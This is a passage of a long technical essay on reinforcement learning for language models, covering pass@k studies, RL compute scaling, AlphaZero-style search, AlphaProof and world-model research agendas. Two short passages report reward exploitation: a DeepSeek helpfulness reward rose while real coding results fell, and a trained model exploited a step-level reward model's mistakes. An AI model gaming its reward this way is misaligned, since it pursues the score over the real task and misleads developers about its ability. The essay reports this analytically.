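A rising pass rate can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more often uses solutions it could already find. To separate the two, researchers let the model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of at least one success is

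1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model (one with pre-training but no RL) solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If RL raises the success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 30% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RL solved more problems than their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to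 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 problems on a grade-school benchmark that the base model solved but rarely got right, 24 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that RL also raised accuracy but not large-*k* scores in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary RL does not extend the range of problems a model can solve. Every attempt fails on the problems that most require a new way of reasoning, so there is no success to reinforce.

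Later experiments found that RL can also widen the range of problems a model solves. Cheng and colleagues measured pass@1024, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, it mostly fell after RL, consistent with the earlier work. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contests, adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change.

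Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies behind the answers, using 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. After RL, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at that question. In one programming question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster binary search. This doesn't prove that RL created the strategy, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

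Chess allows a more precise test of whether RL adds new abilities or amplifies existing ones, because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on records of human games, taught them to write out lines of play, and then used RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The correct moves it raised already had some probability before RL, so RL was amplifying rare moves that the model had learned in pre-training.

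The distinction between adding and reweighting matters less than it seems for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model makes the right choice at each step half the time. It would complete the task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the chance of the right choice at each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time, even though the base model could already make each individual choice. Reweighting alone could therefore greatly extend the tasks a model can do, as long as the pre-trained model sometimes makes the right choice at each step. It wouldn't help with a project that depends on an idea the base model almost never produces.

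Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change their result, and suggested that tasks with many turns might help models find new strategies. The ProRL project, which Khatri and colleagues cite, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported that the model found solution strategies the base model lacked.

### Better pre-training makes RL more productive

If RL mostly amplifies what pre-training provides, its returns should depend on the quality of the pre-trained model. Shen and colleagues tested this with 36 combinations of pre-training and RL amounts. The better a model predicted human chess moves before RL, the better it solved puzzles after a given amount of RL. With more pre-training data, each tenfold increase in RL compute also raised puzzle scores more. They found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, pre-trained on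 between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of training compute to give to RL rather than pre-training rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Starting RL early on a weak model wasted compute, but once the model was good enough, additional pre-training improved it less than additional RL. A curve fitted to all the runs gave a best RL share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million.

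The largest of those budgets was about 10^21 FLOP, at least 10,000 times less than the pre-training of a frontier model, so the percentages may not apply to frontier training. The direction of the result suggests that RL's share of compute should grow with the budget. It also suggests that curves from 2024, based on the base models of the time, may understate the returns to RL on better base models.

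### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME problems. One plots the score against RL compute and the other against inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer questions. Both show compute on a logarithmic scale that covers a factor of 100. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) compares the two slopes and checks the result against a chart from the launch of o3.

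| Chart | Increase in compute | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The slope for RL is about half the slope for inference, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. If 100 times as much inference compute raises the score from 20% to 80%, it takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute to do the same. The 10,000 is rounded, since the figures in the two RL rows imply factors of about 4,300 and 7,400.

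Ord found further support for the rule in comparisons between models. o3 was trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. This fits the rule that a tenfold increase in RL compute should improve performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. GPT-5 also needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. Ord notes that this would fit the rule if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, and a better base model could have produced the same saving.

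An earlier essay by Ord, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model he assumed it was built from. He estimated how much of the reasoning model's gain would remain if it wrote no more tokens than its predecessor, and credited the rest to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
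|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. A developer pays for RL once, but pays for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

These shares don't measure how much RL contributed, because RL also taught the model to use the longer reasoning. Without that training, 30 times as many tokens might have achieved little. One reader of Ord's essay objected to the 10,000-to-100 rule on similar grounds, arguing that extra inference helps a model only up to some level, which RL may raise. The reader asked whether, with 100 times as much inference, the purely pre-trained version of xAI's Grok 4 could match the finished model. If it couldn't, no exchange rate between RL and inference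 would apply to the tasks it still failed.

Ord replied that RL does enable longer reasoning but that users still have to pay for it, which was his point. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference often gives better returns than RL on problems a model can already solve with enough tokens. But it adds that RL has let models do tasks that no amount of inference made possible before, including many of those in METR's tests. These newly possible tasks are the longer ones, so the exchange rate may be least informative about the abilities at issue in the debate over horizons.

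### What another tenfold increase costs

Poor returns matter little when RL is a small part of the training bill. If RL compute is a fraction *s* of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by

(1 + 10s) / (1 + s)

| RL compute before the increase, as a share of pre-training | Share after | Total training compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
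| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

Ord uses the top row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. Raising the total cost of training by 9% for a gain worth three times as much inference is excellent value for a developer. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same gain requires a training run that costs 5.5 times as much as the previous one. In his view, RL compute had grown about a million-fold by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply that total by about a million.

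Developers have published little about where they are on this scale. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were using less compute for RL than for pre-training in late 2025, but probably not much less. These figures are all from 2025, and the shares may have changed considerably since then. They are also hard to reconcile with the early 2026 analysis of METR's data that treated a sizable RL share as still to come.

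In the November 2025 version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expects that 10 or 100 times more RL could still bring "another jump or two" in reasoning ability. After that, he thinks RL can no longer be scaled cheaply. He roughly estimates how much RL further progress would take by comparing it with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier estimates put that at the equivalent of about 1,000 times more inference, which by his rule would take a million times more RL. The million-fold figure combines several rough estimates, so it is much less certain than the slopes on the o1 charts.

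RL could take a large share of the compute budget even if its return on general ability is low, because some skills, as another reader pointed out, come only from practice in a suitable environment. Even if 5% were the best share for RL on skills that pre-training can also teach, developers might still spend most of their compute on RL to get the skills that pre-training can't provide.

Epoch AI considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure limited, because outsiders are estimating slopes from a few points on charts whose scales OpenAI had left unlabelled. The November paper partly addresses this with a labelled version of the o1 charts, which confirms the factor of 100. Better algorithms also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Those experiments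 used far less compute than o1 and o3, so the advantage may not carry over in full. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of total costs, and developers have since had strong reasons to do so.

Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs don't last. The price of a given level of ability has fallen very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, as developers train smaller models to match larger ones, shorten the reasoning and buy better chips. Scoring about 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI charged more per token for the newer model, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. If the overall trend continued, a job that cost $50,000 at first would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Costs may fall more slowly for real work,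 since small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

Cheaper inference makes an ability easier to use widely once a model has it. It helps less with producing the ability before 2030, because the developer must still pay the full cost of the first model to have it.

### Why the slope might be shallow

Ord initially linked the poor returns to the shortage of information in RL. Jacob Hilton, who led the work on how noise grows with the training horizon, replied that a constant shortage lowers the whole curve without making it shallower. The slope changes only if the shortage gets worse as training continues, as it would if episodes grew longer.

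Suppose the length of an episode grows as the *k*-th power of the number of training steps *n*, and each step uses the same number of episodes. The total compute is then

C ∝ 1^k + 2^k + … + n^k ≈ n^(k+1) / (k + 1)

so the number of steps grows only as C^(1/(k+1)). If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is divided by k + 1. When episode length grows in proportion to the number of steps, *k* is 1, and 100 times as much compute pays for only 10 times as many steps. The slope is half what it would be with episodes of constant length.

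Ord accepted the correction and pointed to evidence that *k* was close to 1 in at least one case. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without controlling answer length, the answers grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 steps. Growth in episode length could therefore explain a factor of two, but Ord's comparison with pre-training implied a factor of three. RL had needed six tenfold increases to match two in pre-training.

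Hilton expected the factor to end up between 1.5 and 2, so that matching 100 times more pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL instead of a million times more. One reason was that developers had at first found it cheaper to increase compute than to collect more training problems, and a model trained on the same problems for too long learns things that don't help on the benchmark. As compute becomes expensive, developers have more reason to pay for new problems, which should lower the factor.

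A developer can also limit the length of episodes, as Khatri and colleagues did by cutting off the model's reasoning at a fixed number of tokens. With a fixed limit, *k* eventually falls to zero and the penalty stops growing. But in their comparison, the tighter limit on output length led to a lower ceiling.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much compute a gradual move to long-horizon RL would take. Suppose a developer starts with ten-minute exercises and ends with forty-hour projects, which makes episodes 240 times longer, and that the number of steps grows tenfold over the same period. Then *k* is about 2.4, and the tenfold increase in steps takes about 2,400 times as much compute. This assumes that compute is proportional to task length and that the model learns no more from a step on a forty-hour project than from a step on an exercise. If the model can learn skills from long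 projects that it can't learn from exercises, the developer may still gain by using them.

### Curves for short tasks

Nearly all of these measurements come from short mathematics and coding problems. In the main experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the model could write about 14,000 tokens per attempt, which takes less than two and a half minutes at 100 tokens a second. An attempt at their longer limit takes under six minutes. The o1 and o3 training curves show scores on AIME problems, which the model answers in a single response. These results therefore measure the returns to short-horizon RL on short tasks. They don't directly measure the returns to long-horizon RL or how well short-horizon RL prepares a model for long tasks.

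Khatri and colleagues leave RL on agentic and multi-turn tasks to future work. A comparable curve for long-horizon RL would require several training runs, each with a different amount of compute, on tasks that take hours, as well as equally long test tasks. The curve could be much shallower, because episodes are longer and success is rarer, but it could also have a higher ceiling.

The chess experiments give a small indication that good returns on short problems can hide a weakness on longer ones. As RL continued, the models Shen and colleagues examined considered more alternatives at each move, chose better among them, and scored higher on puzzles. But they hardly looked any further ahead, and they still struggled to find lines of play longer than five moves.

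## The record of model-based reinforcement learning

Unlike the small chess models that Shen and colleagues trained, DeepMind's AlphaZero is designed to search possible continuations before every move. The search result immediately gives its network a better training target. Advocates of model-based RL expect this approach to work far beyond games. So far, DeepMind has extended it from board games to video games and formal mathematics.

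### How AlphaZero learns

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started with a neural network with random parameters, so its first outputs were guesses. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

During training, the program chooses each move with a tree search of 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program averages this into its running estimate for every move along the line. At each point the simulation follows the move with the highest score. A simplified version of the rule is

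score(a) = Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found so far after move *a*, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries and *c* is a constant. Suppose N is 100 and *c* is 1. The network's favourite move has a probability of 0.6, 60 tries and an average value of 0.1, so it scores about 0.2. A second move has a probability of 0.3, 30 tries and an average value of 0.3. It scores about 0.4, so the next simulation follows the second move.

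The search therefore corrects the network. If the network gave three moves 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search tried them 200, 560 and 40 times, the corrected shares are 25%, 70% and 5%. The program picks its move at random in these proportions and plays on, choosing the moves for both sides. When the game ends, it adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log P(a)

where *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the value the network gave the position, and π(a) is the search's share for each move. (The full formula adds a small penalty on large parameters.) The first term moves the value towards the result. The second moves the network's probabilities towards the search's shares. A better network then makes the next search better.

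AlphaZero gets feedback at every move of a long game because its search compares the alternatives in each position and produces corrected move probabilities to train on. In a 100-move game, ordinary RL learns only from the final result, while AlphaZero also learns from 100 sets of corrected probabilities. In the terms used for language models, its move probabilities train on a very short horizon, because each search finishes within a fraction of a second. Its value estimate still trains on the result of the whole game, but predicting who will win from a position is easier than working out which of 100 moves decided the game. Once these predictions are good, the search can use them to judge moves whose consequences come long after the last move it examines.

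Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. The chess network trained for nine hours on 44 million games and overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero lost no games, although it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of chess to compute the position that follows each hypothetical move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces those rules with a learned model with three parts. The first turns the program's observations into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.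 The third predicts move probabilities and a value from the hidden state.

Training only requires the model to predict rewards, values and the actions the search selects, so the hidden state doesn't have to describe the board or the screen and can leave out details that don't affect any decision.

MuZero also doesn't need to wait for the end of a long video game. Its target for the value at step *t* is

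z_t = u_(t+1) + γ·u_(t+2) + … + γ^(n−1)·u_(t+n) + γ^n·ν_(t+n)

which adds up the next *n* real rewards and then uses the search's own estimate, ν, for everything after them. This shortens the training horizon to *n* steps. It also creates the kind of chain of estimates in which Park and colleagues later found errors building up.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also beat the best model-free program in 42 of 57 Atari video games. A version that relearned from its earlier play reached a median score of 731% of human performance after 200 million frames per game, compared with 431% for the best model-free program given the same amount of play.

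Longer search during play helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it kept getting stronger with up to ten seconds of search per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate, and MuZero played well with only one. But search still seems to have mattered during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the search and replaced MuZero's training objective with a common model-free one, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This comparison covers only one game, and the new objective may explain part of the difference.

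These programs needed enormous amounts of practice. AlphaZero played 21 million games to learn Go, which would take a professional playing five games a day 11,500 years, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The paper's own program, EfficientZero, builds on MuZero and learned Atari games from two hours of play each. It reached a median of 109% of human performance, close to what DQN, an older model-free program, achieved with 500 times as much play.

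EfficientZero made three changes to MuZero. The most important for long tasks gives the model another way to learn what happens next. MuZero learns this only through rewards, values and the search's choices, which provide little information when rewards are rare. EfficientZero also compares the hidden state it predicted with the one it computes from the next real screen. Each comparison covers at least a few hundred numbers, so the model learns from every step even if no reward arrives. This is one way to address the shortage of information that Ord describes.

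The second change is to predict the total reward over the next few steps instead of the exact moment of each reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, it's easy to predict that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball, but hard to predict on which frame. The third change uses the current model to correct value targets from old play.

EfficientZero shows that a learned model can greatly reduce the experience a program needs to learn a game. It learned each game from scratch, so its results are not evidence that skill transfers between games.

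### What games provide

A search needs a way to find out what each action would lead to. In chess, the rules determine this exactly, and running software comes close. A developer can copy a half-built booking system, try a different database layout in each copy and run the tests in all of them. But this is much slower than simulating chess, where AlphaZero's 800 simulations took 40 milliseconds. If one simulated step on the booking system takes a second, a search of 800 steps takes over 13 minutes, and a project of 1,000 actions with a search before each one takes about nine days.

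Nobody can copy the clinic's receptionists, so a system that planned around them would need a learned model of how they behave. As Ye and colleagues point out, such a model becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. Work with other people also involves chance and hidden information. The original MuZero made no allowance for chance, since it predicted a single outcome for each action, and it didn't address games with hidden information, such as poker.

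Games also have a result that nobody disputes. In software, acceptance tests are a reasonable substitute, but they don't cover everything a customer such as a clinic wants, and a model trained to judge the work can be a worse substitute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes training with a reward model that scored helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the reasoning model's results on programming contests fell. Search could make this problem worse, because it selects the options with the highest estimated value, including those that the estimate overrates.

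AlphaZero also trained on 44 million games of chess. At 40 milliseconds a move, a 100-move game took about four seconds, so even games with many moves took little time. Running 44 million ten-hour projects would take about 50,000 machine-years. Self-play also adjusts the difficulty automatically, but no comparable process produces a series of slightly harder booking systems.

A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from perhaps 100,000, which gives about 10 billion possible two-token sequences. At 35 legal moves per position, a chess program would have to look between six and seven moves ahead to consider that many sequences.

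AI research may meet these conditions better than most work, which matters if Cotra is right that automating it would be enough. Its experiments run on computers, often produce a numerical result and can restart from a saved copy. But a training experiment can take days, so a search over experiments would have to rely mostly on predicted results.

### AlphaProof and formal mathematics

Formal mathematics resembles a board game more than most intellectual work does. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a mathematician builds a proof from commands called tactics, and the software checks whether the proof is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean.

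AlphaProof uses a 3-billion-parameter network to generate tactics and estimate how many steps remain. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean, which shows exactly what is left to prove after each one. When a tactic splits a theorem into several parts, the search has to prove all of them, so it values the position by the part that looks hardest and concentrates on it.

Theorem proving has no opponent to practise against, so DeepMind used a Gemini language model to translate about 1 million human-written problems into about 80 million formal ones. Even mistranslated problems were useful practice, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove each statement. A scheduler favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only on some attempts, which keeps success rates in the range where Patel said a model learns most.

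AlphaProof's main phase of RL took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip). The system needed less search as it trained. The final network solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, while earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more simulations.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the problem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of each one, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on them alongside the original. The table shows how much each use of extra compute helped on past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry.

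| Method | Average compute per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

The setting in the last row uses 360,000 times as much compute as the one in the first. Even with that much compute, AlphaProof solved only 20% of the combinatorics problems, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory. So perfect checking and unlimited practice didn't make it equally strong in every area, even within competition mathematics.

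### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek tried tree search on ordinary reasoning text while developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model divided its answers into steps, and a search guided by a value model explored the alternatives. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for the failure. First, text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the team limited how many the search could explore from each point, and the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. Second, the team found it hard to train the value model, which guides every step of the search, to judge partial answers well. Without good values, the search didn't improve the model, so the two never began improving each other as they do in AlphaZero.

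Reward models that score individual steps also failed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. The model being trained could also exploit the reward model's mistakes, and correcting for this required retraining the reward model.

Lean largely removes these difficulties. A tactic is a well-defined step, Lean rejects invalid ones, and the remaining goals describe the state of the proof exactly. Lean doesn't check whether a valid step is useful, so AlphaProof still has to learn values, but it can learn them from complete proofs that are known to be correct. The two cases suggest that the obstacle for DeepSeek was the feedback available in ordinary text, and that tree search can work with a language model when the feedback is better.

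DeepSeek's failure is limited evidence against these methods. Both attempts came early in R1's development, and *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't present them as proof that the methods can't work. DeepSeek also had little need to persist, because training R1 with rewards for correct final answers worked well. R1 solved 79.8% of problems on the 2024 AIME, about twice the 39.2% of DeepSeek's earlier model V3.

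Other researchers have kept putting search inside RL training. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds a tree in which each branch is a reasoning step instead of a token. AlphaZero's search starts from the root each time, but *DeepSearch* compares all the unfinished lines of reasoning in the tree and extends the most promising one. It then extracts correct, incorrect and incomplete solutions, with a value for each step. This addresses both of DeepSeek's complaints, since the tree has fewer branches and the values come from the search itself. The method still needs problems whose answers a program can check.

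### The Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

DeepMind entered AlphaProof in the 2024 IMO, together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. For the four problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then solved three of the five problems, including one that only five contestants solved, after two to three days of training on variants of each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

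Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28 out of 42, one point below the gold threshold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the solutions.

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general language model had scored 35 points on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. The IMO's markers graded the solutions from Google's Gemini Deep Think, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

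| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | OpenAI and Gemini models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 each |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 each |
| Gold threshold | 29 | 35 |
| Time | Up to three days per problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Form of the problems | Translated into formal language by hand | Original wording |
| Checking | Lean verified AlphaProof's three proofs | Human graders only |

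The results show that a language model can reach this standard without working in Lean or practising for days on variants of each problem. This weakens the claim that advanced mathematical reasoning needs an AlphaZero-style system. The *Nature* paper on AlphaProof, published in November 2025, still describes the IMO as out of reach for language models, although the July results had already shown otherwise.

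But the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The problems were different, and the 2025 systems benefited from another year of progress in base models. AlphaProof's network had only 3 billion parameters. Neither company published how much compute its 2025 model used, and a model that runs many attempts in parallel can use a lot of compute in 4.5 hours. The 2025 models also used RL, and Google described Deep Think as exploring several lines of reasoning at once, which resembles a search. A developer would have to train the same base model with and without tree search, on the same problems and with equal compute, to isolate its effect.

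If Lean accepts a proof, that proof is guaranteed to establish the formal statement. A proof in English needs an expert to check it, which is manageable for six Olympiad problems but not for the millions of attempts in a training run.

### What the advocates propose

Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. His investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the goal as a "superlearner" that learns everything it knows from its own experience, without pre-training or imitation of people. Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided an amazing shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source, in an interview quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*.

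*Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, and that in September it hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, including Junhyuk Oh, who has used AI to discover new RL algorithms. Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

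The best evidence for learning without human data is AlphaZero, which started from random play and rediscovered the common chess openings. AlphaProof, which Silver also worked on, went beyond games but is weaker evidence because it relied on human data, which Ineffable plans to do without. AlphaProof's network trained first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on human-written Lean proofs, and its exercises came from problems people had written.

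Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, had set out a broader version of the idea in April 2025 in a paper on the "Era of Experience". They predict that agents will learn mainly from experience and that this will eventually provide far more data than people have written, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that the agents would use world models, or internal simulations, to predict the consequences of their actions and would keep adapting for months or years.

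This proposal combines long-horizon experience with short-horizon feedback. The agent's experience is as long as any in Cotra's long-horizon case, and some results still take a year to arrive. In the meantime, the world model is supposed to provide quick feedback, as search does in AlphaZero, so the proposal depends on how well the agent can predict distant consequences.

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also wants world models, but much less RL. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that learns how the world works mainly by observing it. The system would predict an abstract description of what comes next, rather than every pixel, and choose actions by searching for a sequence whose predicted outcome meets its goals. Meta tested part of this in V-JEPA 2 (2025), which learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of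 robot recordings. It could plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms in laboratories where it hadn't trained. LeCun is continuing this work at AMI Labs, which Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)* lists among Ineffable's competitors.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks, based on neuroscience, that the human brain runs a form of model-based RL, in which a world model learns continuously from prediction errors and innate circuits supply the rewards. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models won't reach superintelligence, but that an undiscovered, more brain-like method could do so with surprisingly little compute. Compute forecasts based on today's training methods would then be of little use for predicting when that would happen. If his account of the brain is correct, people are evidence that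 such a method exists, but not that researchers are close to finding it.

World-model agents have made progress on longer tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, on recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. The agent learned a simulation of the game, practised inside it with RL, and then found diamonds in the real game, a task that can take over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It never practised in the real game, so a learned simulator can replace some of the unlimited play that AlphaZero needed. But it found diamonds in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. The task was also long only in its number of steps, since 20,000 actions take less than 20 minutes in Minecraft.

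### How much of the loop language models already have

RL on language models already resembles part of AlphaZero's loop, because a model's own successful attempts become training data for a better model. AlphaProof is based on AlphaZero, but its training is closer to RL on language models. It discards failed attempts and trains its network to suggest the tactics that appeared in its successful proofs and disproofs. AlphaZero instead trains its network to match the share of search visits each move received in every position, whether or not the player wins.

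Language models also do some searching within their answers. *DeepSeek-R1* counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's reasoning and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. A model that writes "wait" and tries another approach is searching without a separate program to manage the search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this self-correction wouldn't have emerged if DeepSeek had rewarded each step. That is plausible, because scoring each step might penalise a wrong turn that the model later corrects, but DeepSeek didn't test it.

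The most important missing part is a training target at each decision that is better than the model's own choice. Ordinary RL can reinforce only the complete attempts that the model happens to produce. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. A search that could recognise each wrong step immediately would need to try only about 40 steps, and the model could then learn from the result. This depends on reliably estimating the value of partial solutions, which DeepSeek couldn't train a model to do.

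Language models also lack a world model that they test against what happens. Pre-training teaches them a lot about the world, and a model can predict that a database layout will make the double-booking rule difficult to implement. But if the project succeeds anyway, RL reinforces the wrong prediction along with the rest of the attempt. EfficientZero corrects its predictions at every step. A developer could similarly train a coding agent to predict the output of each command it runs. The logs already contain the true outputs, so this feedback would arrive within seconds even on a forty-hour project.

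A third gap is learning during use. AlphaProof trained its network on variants of a single Olympiad problem while it was trying to solve that problem, whereas developers normally fix a language model's parameters before release. A released model can take notes on the clinic's system, but it doesn't train on variants of the clinic's problems. AlphaProof could train this way because Lean checked every attempt. A model working for the clinic would need some other way to tell which of its attempts were good.

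## What the growing task lengths of released systems show

Released language models mostly lack AlphaZero's tree search and a world model that they keep correcting, but the tasks they can complete have become much longer. METR put the 50% task time horizon at one hour for a model released in February 2025, and at about 12 hours for one released a year later. On one of the two main views of training, long episodes are the bottleneck, so each doubling of the horizon should take more time or compute than the last, because developers have to train on longer and longer tasks. On the other view, short skills compound, so steady gains in reliability should keep extending the horizon without any training on long tasks.

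### How METR measures the horizon

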